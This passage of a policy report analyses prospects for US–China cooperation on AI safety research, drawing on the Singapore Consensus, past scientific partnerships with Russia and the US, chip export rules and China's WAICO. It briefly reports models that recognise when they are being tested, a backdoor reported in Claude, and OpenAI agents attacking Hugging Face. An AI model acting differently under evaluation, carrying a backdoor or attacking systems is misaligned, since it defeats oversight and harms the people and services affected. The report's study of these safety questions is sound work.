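| Giving an AI agent access only to what its task requires | Yes | Very little |
| A threshold at which developers must pause and run more tests | Mostly | Agreement on how to measure it |
| Removing dangerous material from training data | Partly | A list of what to remove, which could itself help an attacker |
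| Detecting whether a model behaves differently during tests | Partly | Access to advanced models, to confirm that the method works |
| Chips that keep a tamper-resistant record of how companies use them | No | Details of the chip design, and joint testing |

Ding also applies his finding to proposed "permissive action links for AI". A rule requiring two people to approve an agent's most dangerous actions would be simple to explain. A lock built into chips to stop a stolen model from running would be much harder to share, because each side would want to check the other's hardware for backdoors.

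The comparison with permissive action links is limited because an AI safety method may also help a company improve its product, while a permissive action link couldn't help a Soviet general improve a warhead. AI research also consists largely of code and text, and Chinese developers already have strong engineers, so they might need only a short description of a method that would have taken a less advanced country years to copy. This makes it easier to spread safety methods, but also easier to give away a commercial advantage by accident.

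### The agenda that scientists agreed in Singapore

In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. They included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, all speaking for themselves. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), divides the field into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use.

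The participants argued that competitors could cooperate in "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers would benefit from sharing widely. They compared this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety. Their first example of such an area was risk thresholds, such as the point at which a model gives a hacker an unacceptable amount of help.

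The agenda cites Bucknall and colleagues but covers much more. It includes ways to design and train safer models, an area that is not among the four in the table and where spillover like that from RLHF is most likely. It also lists some risk evaluations as suitable for cooperation, which fits the table's moderate ratings if governments test for problems such as false or biased answers and leave out weapons.

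A second meeting in May 2026 produced an update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev. It adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. The contributors estimated that open-weight models were only three to 12 months behind the best closed ones. They therefore wanted research on faster repair of software flaws, better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and shared reporting of serious incidents. Much of this research would help countries protect themselves without giving anyone a more capable model.

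The update also recommends hardware that would let companies or governments prove they are keeping a commitment without exposing trade secrets. By Ding's reasoning, this is one of the hardest items on the agenda to develop with a rival, although it could be among the most useful.

A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including limited access, a record of what agents do and the ability to interrupt them. It draws on rules and guidance from the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union. The principles are close to what Bucknall and colleagues call protocols, and companies could adopt many of them without waiting for new research. The contributors acknowledge that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, so the difficulty in those cases is getting companies to use those methods.

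### What Americans and Chinese have done together

The Singapore meetings are the clearest recent example of American and Chinese developers working on the same safety document. Contributors to the 2026 Singapore Consensus came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. Two contributors work for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, but the list includes nobody employed by an American federal agency.

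This is mostly what Bucknall and colleagues call coordination. The contributors agreed on which questions matter, but they did not do the research together, and no company or government has to fund it.

Academics have collaborated more closely. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, and has stayed ahead since. Most American papers had no foreign co-author.

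Scientists can also use a rival's results without working with the rival. The 2026 agenda discusses models that recognise when someone is testing them. It cites a test of an Anthropic model by Apollo Research, a British organisation, and work on the same problem by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai. Each group can try to repeat the other's published findings on its own models.

The American and Chinese governments have published no joint safety research. Two researchers at Sandia, the American nuclear weapons laboratory where engineers developed permissive action links, wrote *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025). The paper proposes bringing more technical experts into unofficial talks and having the national laboratories help run them. It also suggests working with Britain and Japan if relations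 with China become too poor.

### The security case against sharing

American critics of cooperation argue that China would gain more than it gave. According to Kimmel, they say Chinese negotiators have reason to prolong talks and concede little because China benefits from the status quo. They also point to weak enforcement of earlier promises and to distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one.

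Past technology partnerships support part of this argument. Bucknall and colleagues note that American joint ventures in China gave the Chinese technology industry a significant boost. But research done in China has also benefited other countries. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper neural networks, and developers around the world adopted the design.

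Kimmel thinks Chinese officials may see some proposed safety agreements as a disguised attempt to hold China back. He compares this to nuclear weapons, where China seems to prefer building up its forces over negotiating limits from a weaker position. A Chinese official might therefore welcome research on incident reporting but object to research on counting chips, even though both have low ratings in the table.

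Kimmel accepts many of the critics' points but thinks they count only against particular forms of cooperation. Distillation, for example, is a good reason to limit a rival's access to models, but it has little bearing on a shared definition of an incident. He would leave export controls to economic negotiations and begin by exchanging information that takes little effort to share, about dangers both countries face.

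In his poll, the topics that experts rated highest for feasibility and value combined included AI's potential to help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But detailed tests of those abilities are also among the most sensitive information governments could share. Governments could start with less sensitive information, such as how to screen DNA orders, but that would leave out the most important tests.

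A promise is also easier to check if it concerns something measurable. In 2015 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support the theft of trade secrets to help its companies. The agreement did not last, and Kimmel observes that neither side trusted the other to judge its intentions. Inspectors checking a limit on computing power would at least have a quantity to measure.

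### Does shared safety research speed up the race?

People who want to slow AI development have a different objection, that a joint safety agenda from American and Chinese scientists would let companies and governments claim that someone is managing the dangers and carry on racing. The Singapore agenda gives this concern some support. Its contributors wanted a trusted system that would allow "maximal space for innovation", and in 2026 they described uncertainty about safety as an obstacle to adoption.

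Better safety methods could increase the total danger. Hatz describes a model of technology races in which investment in safety encourages competitors to release less mature systems sooner. Suppose two companies each have a system with a 10% chance of causing a serious accident, and only one is willing to release at that risk. A shared method cuts each system's chance to 6%, and both companies release. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one rises from 10% to 1 − 0.94², or about 11.6%, although each system is safer.

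This result depends on the numbers assumed. If both companies would have released anyway, the shared method would have reduced the chance of an accident from 19% to 11.6%. This second case seems closer to the present situation, because American and Chinese companies are already releasing powerful models without waiting for a joint research programme. The second case would be less realistic if governments were seriously considering a pause and a new safety method persuaded them it was unnecessary.

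Verification research is less open to this objection because governments would need it to enforce a pause. Sharing methods that make models more reliable is harder to defend because they also give companies more to sell. But if a rival is denied these methods and releases its models anyway, an accident there could harm both countries.

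## Why some scientific cooperation survives political conflict

Research that two governments both want can still stop when they quarrel over something else. Two recent shocks allow a comparison of how institutions cope. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its scientific partners had to decide whether to keep working with it. In January 2025, the United States began leaving international bodies it had helped create, including the WHO and later the IPCC. An institution can survive after cooperation between rivals ends, so the survival of each needs a separate explanation.

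### Russia's partners after 2022

In March 2022 the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status and stopped new projects with Russian institutes. It let the scientists already working there stay until 30 November 2024, when it ended its cooperation agreement with Russia. About 500 scientists at Russian institutes then lost access to the laboratory, although Russians employed by universities elsewhere could stay. CERN also had to find about 40 million Swiss francs that Russia had been expected to contribute to the upgrade of the Large Hadron Collider.

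CERN made an exception for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna. It suspended the institute's observer status in 2022 but kept its cooperation agreement with the institute in 2024, over Ukraine's objections, because the institute is an intergovernmental organisation with members outside Russia. A Russian physicist employed there could therefore continue working on a CERN experiment that a colleague from a Moscow university had to leave.

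Russia remained a full member of ITER. In November 2022 a ship left St Petersburg with a ring-shaped magnet about nine metres across that Russia had built for the reactor. The ITER agreement has no procedure for expelling a member. Because members contribute mostly components rather than money, the others would also have had to order replacements for Russia's parts if they had excluded it.

On the International Space Station, Russian engines raise the orbit, while American solar panels supply most of the power and American gyroscopes keep the station correctly oriented. In July 2022 the head of Roscosmos, Russia's space agency, announced that Russia would leave after 2024. By April 2023 Russia had agreed to stay until 2028, although the 1998 agreement governing the station allowed it to leave with a year's notice. NASA and Roscosmos also began carrying one of each other's crew on their flights,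 so that both countries would have someone aboard even if one side's spacecraft could not fly.

The European Space Agency suspended its work with Roscosmos on the ExoMars rover in March 2022 and ended it in July. The rover was due to launch on a Russian rocket that September and land on a Russian platform, and the split delayed its launch to 2028. Germany switched off eROSITA, its X-ray telescope on a Russian spacecraft, within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, even though the telescope was working well. Both decisions deprived scientists of years of data, but neither put a crew at risk.

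### How the United States left the WHO

President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the WHO on 20 January 2025. The WHO's constitution has no clause on leaving, but when the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to withdraw after a year's notice, provided the country paid its dues for the current financial year. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. By then the United States owed about $260 million for 2024 and 2025, and the WHO had no practical way to collect it.

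The United States had given the WHO about $1.3 billion over 2022 and 2023, mostly in voluntary contributions. This was roughly a sixth of the organization's income. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. In November 2025 it expected to lose 2,371 of its 9,401 posts, about a quarter, by mid-2026 through redundancies, retirements and other departures. The other members agreed to raise their mandatory contributions by 20%, which replaced only part of the money.

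The organisation kept its main functions. It completed the Pandemic Agreement, apart from the missing annex, and its influenza network went on choosing vaccine strains with American participation. But because of one member's decision, it had lost a large part of its staff, including people who would have helped poorer countries detect outbreaks.

### How the United States left the IPCC

American officials stopped taking part in the IPCC almost a year before the formal withdrawal. In February 2025 they stayed away from a meeting in Hangzhou, and NASA cancelled the contract for staff who supported the IPCC's working group on mitigation. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the government to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC.

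The order had little legal effect, because the IPCC has no treaty of its own and no compulsory fee. Any member state of the United Nations or the World Meteorological Organization may take part, so a later American government could return by sending a delegation. The United States had usually given about $2 million a year, which is trivial for the American government but substantial for the IPCC, which has a small budget and depends on voluntary contributions.

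A group of American universities took over nominating the IPCC's American authors, who work unpaid. The IPCC therefore kept much of the American expertise it needed, even though it lost the US government's money and approval. The dispute over its timetable has been at least as damaging, and the governments responsible for it are still members.

### Testing the explanations

The table compares seven relationships. The ratings are rough, especially those for domestic benefits, which depend on how each government saw its interests at the time.

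| | CERN and Russia | CERN and Dubna | ITER and Russia | Space station | ExoMars | WHO and US | IPCC and US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Did the tie survive?** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Each side physically needed the other | Little | Little | Yes | Yes | Mostly one way | No | No |
| Rules made a break difficult | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| A formula fixed each side's share of costs | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
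| Separate from military work | Yes | Disputed | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Neutral host | Yes | Partly | No | No host | No host | Yes | Yes |
| Government saw large benefits at home | Some | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Heavy dependence on one funder | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

Being based in a neutral country did not protect scientific cooperation from political conflict. CERN, the WHO and the IPCC are all based in Geneva and all lost a major partner, while Russia stayed in the ITER reactor project in France, a NATO member. Separation from military work did not protect cooperation either. CERN ended its agreement with Russia even though CERN's convention forbids military research, while NASA kept working with Roscosmos, whose companies also make Russia's nuclear missiles.

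Physical interdependence fits the cases better, but ExoMars and eROSITA show its limits. Europe needed a Russian rocket and landing platform to reach Mars, whereas Russia could manage without the rover. Germany and Russia had a working telescope that neither could operate alone, but stopping it was less damaging than the political consequences of carrying on. Dependence therefore has to be mutual, and both governments have to care enough about what the partners would lose.

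Cooperation is also more likely to survive when a partner would take a long time to replace. A government that breaks off relations loses the partner's contribution until it finds a replacement, and the longer that takes, the more likely the loss is to outweigh the political gain. Neither Russia nor the United States could quickly replace the other's part of the space station, but CERN could replace Russia's contribution with money and extra work from other members.

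Exit rules had a smaller effect. ITER's members couldn't expel Russia, but Russia could have left and did not. The notice period gave the WHO a year to prepare for the American withdrawal but did not prevent it. CERN's agreement with Russia renewed automatically, but the Council ended it, which only required giving notice at least six months before the five-year term ended. ITER's members would have had to find a way round their treaty to remove Russia.

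An institution's funding affects how much damage a break causes more than how likely a break is. Russia was never a member of CERN and paid only a small part of its costs, so the laboratory lost useful people and equipment but did not have to shrink by a quarter. The WHO had relied much more on a single government. A fixed formula for contributions helps only if they are large enough to run the organisation and members pay them.

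The institute at Dubna is an exception to the dependence explanation, because CERN could have managed without it. CERN kept it as a partner partly because it was not legally a Russian national institute, which gave CERN's members a reason to treat it differently from those that were. That was a political choice, and another council might have treated an institute near Moscow as Russian.

### The organisations that disappeared

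The cases above come from well-known institutions, which are more likely to be survivors. Historians write books about CERN, while an exchange programme that ended after two years may leave only a few letters. Suppose 40 joint projects faced a political crisis and 20 survived, and that 12 of the survivors and 12 of the failures were in neutral countries. Neutrality made no difference, but it would look important to someone who studied only the survivors.

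Statistical studies avoid part of this problem by including organisations that died. In *Death of international organizations* (2020), Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni examined intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 and found that more than a third no longer existed. External shocks such as wars were a leading immediate cause. Organisations were more likely to die if they were new, had few members or lacked a central structure.

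In *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (2021), Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra studied 150 organisations and found that those with larger secretariats tended to live longer. Staff can look for new tasks and donors when a member loses interest. But governments may also give more staff to organisations they already intend to keep, so adding staff will not necessarily save a body its members do not value.

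An organisation can also survive without achieving much. Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) found that only about half of the regional economic organisations she studied were working properly, while about 38% were "zombies" that still existed but made little progress towards their goals. A US–China dialogue on AI could end up the same way if officials keep meeting without exchanging anything useful.

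One departure can encourage others. In *Hello, goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas studied about 200 withdrawals from international organizations. They found that states were more likely to leave when their preferences diverged from those of other members and when an important member had already left. Two weeks after Trump ordered the US to leave the WHO, Argentina announced that it would leave too.

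These studies cover organisations of all kinds, most of them not scientific. They are still relevant to AI because the bodies that connect American and Chinese AI experts have nearly all the features associated with an early end. They are new and small, and the official dialogue has no secretariat.

### American and Chinese scientists

Deng Xiaoping and President Carter signed a science and technology agreement in January 1979, soon after their countries established diplomatic relations. The two governments usually renewed it every five years. When it came up for renewal in August 2023, American critics argued that it helped China acquire technology with military uses. The governments extended it for only six months at a time, and it lapsed in August 2024.

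In December 2024 the United States and China signed a new five-year version of their science and technology agreement, backdated to the August expiry. It covers only basic research between government agencies and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI and semiconductors. It also has stronger provisions on researchers' safety and access to data, and lets either party end the agreement if the other does not comply. The agreement survived because both governments gave up the parts they found most threatening. In 2029, either government will again be able to end it by not renewing it.

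Scientists do not need this agreement to write papers together, and for decades their joint papers became more common. That growth stopped around 2020. Richard Van Noorden reported in *Nature* in 2022 that the number of joint American and Chinese papers had fallen the year before, and that the number of authors who listed institutions in both countries had dropped by more than 20% in three years. The pandemic had stopped most travel. The US Justice Department had also prosecuted academics under its China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022.

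Official suspicion can affect scientists who are never charged. In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues (2024) compared American life scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues with those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. After American health officials began investigating foreign ties in 2018, the first group's productivity fell relative to the second's, especially when papers were weighted by how often they were cited.

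Joint research on AI held up longer. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that the number of American and Chinese collaborations on AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021. The 2021 total was still two and a half times that of the next pair of countries, Britain and China, but it grew by only 2.1% that year, the slowest rate of the period. China has remained the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers in AI safety.

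The prize essay in China Focus argues that research on AI governance lasted because it never needed government sponsorship. Private foundations paid for the Brookings–Tsinghua talks. Climate cooperation, by contrast, relied on leaders and senior envoys, and it shrank when the US government withdrew its support. The contrast is useful but applies only to unofficial research. The new intergovernmental dialogue on AI depends on two leaders, just as climate cooperation did.

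Governments can also restrict unofficial contact that foundations pay for, because governments issue the visas. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), the Tsinghua researcher Xiao Qian writes that opportunities for Chinese and American researchers to meet have become increasingly limited. She wants them to be able to talk without worrying that they will later have trouble travelling.

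### The chip rule of November 2026

The United States tightened its controls on AI chips just before the leaders met in Shenzhen. Chinese companies had got round earlier export rules by renting American chips in data centres outside China. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated this remote access at a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

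The Commerce Department released its response on 16 November. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in China or another restricted country. The rule can also apply to chips already in place if a data centre later starts using them this way. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

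The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, or about 15,800 units (1,979 × 8). The limit is therefore about 760 of these chips, close to the 750 given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second for training, 750 of them would need more than four years for a run of 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips for smaller projects, but not enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

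Officials will consider licence applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Its stated purpose is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing controls. Chinese companies' dependence on American chips for computing power was always one-sided, because American developers did not need Chinese data centres. Like Europe's reliance on Russia for ExoMars, this dependence gave the supplier leverage without giving both sides a reason to continue cooperating.

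Xiao had recommended in September that the two governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, but Trump and Xi still met that day, and both were friendly. Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

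The meeting is some evidence that contact between the leaders can survive a dispute over chips. But they also had reasons to meet that were unrelated to AI. Trump wanted China to buy more American farm products, and their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. The incident channel was not yet operating by mid-November, and messages still went mainly through direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Communication that depends on these officials' personal relationships may end when they leave office.

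### China's new AI organisation

China has meanwhile founded its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed the agreement creating it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). By August it had 38 founding members, none of them from the G7 or the European Union. Xinhua reported that China was the first to ratify the agreement, in November.

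The Russian analyst Anna Sytnik describes the organisation's terms in *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026), an article for the newspaper *Kommersant*. Each member has one vote. The council seeks consensus and, if it cannot reach one, decides by a two-thirds majority (26 votes if all 38 founders took part). The organisation may deal only with civilian AI. China has offered developing countries 5,000 training places and has promised 30 countries a weather-warning system, so members can expect some benefit at home.

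WAICO lacks other protections. The agreement does not limit any one donor's share of the funding or require a public register of contributions. It creates no permanent independent scientific body, although the organisation intends to help coordinate technical standards. If China pays for most of the work, other members may hesitate to oppose it even though they have equal votes, and WAICO would be in serious trouble if China lost interest.

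China's ambassador in Washington has invited the United States to join Waico, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. The United States is unlikely to accept. It is building its own group, Pax Silica, to protect the supply of chips and other AI technology. On 15 November the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on securing these supply chains. China objected to "closed, exclusive groupings".

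Rival organisations can still cooperate. CERN and Dubna, on opposite sides of the Cold War, exchanged scientists for decades. Kazakhstan already belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, and Singapore, a Pax Silica participant, is considering China's invitation. But Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries joining the Chinese system could lose their place in the American one. If Washington acted on it, the American system would lose some of the countries best placed to connect the two groups.

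### Supports that could be built for AI

American and Chinese cooperation on AI has few of the features that kept Russia in ITER and the space station. Some of the missing features would be much easier to create than others.

| Possible support | Present situation | What the governments could do |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual dependence | Mostly one-sided, and both governments are wary of it | Start joint work to which each side contributes something the other lacks |
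| Rules that make a break harder | No published rules for the dialogue or incident channel | Agree a calendar and a notice period, and let the arrangements continue unless one side ends them |
| Reliable funding | Foundations pay for much of the unofficial contact | Add more donors, including governments that host meetings |
| Separation from military work | Leaders discuss civilian and military AI together | Give civilian technical experts a separate group |
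| A trusted host | Singapore has hosted scientists from both countries | Use several countries, and guarantee visas |
| Benefits at home | Warnings could help both countries stop attacks and accidents | Begin with dangers that neither government can detect alone |
| Independence from individual leaders | Senior officials handle most communication | Appoint permanent contacts in the relevant agencies |

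Mutual dependence is the most useful support for cooperation and the hardest to create. No AI safety project yet resembles a space station that needs both partners' equipment. Xiao points to a smaller example from July 2026, when an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. But American officials have considered additional security reviews of Chinese models, and Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese government database reported a backdoor in it. Each government sees reliance on the other's AI as a weakness, so neither is likely to increase it just to make cooperation last.

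The governments could try something more limited, such as a joint record of failures in software that both countries use. Each would have reports that the other could not get elsewhere, and ending the exchange would cut both off from the other's reports. The record would work only if both kept contributing, and a government that suspected the other of withholding its best information would have little reason to keep sharing its own.

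Permanent contacts would be simpler to arrange. Xiao suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and later expanding them into a fuller crisis system. She also notes that much of the expertise is in companies and universities, while only governments have the authority to manage a national crisis. Each contact would therefore need a quick way to reach the developers. This arrangement costs little and reveals no model weights, and a new president or minister could inherit it.

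The governments could also agree that an AI incident channel would stay open by default until one of them gave six months' notice. The 1979 science agreement lapsed because both sides had to act to renew it. Either government could still refuse to answer, as China did when the American defence secretary called in 2023, or give notice, as CERN did to Russia. But closing the channel would require a deliberate decision, and the notice period would give officials who valued the channel time to argue for keeping it.
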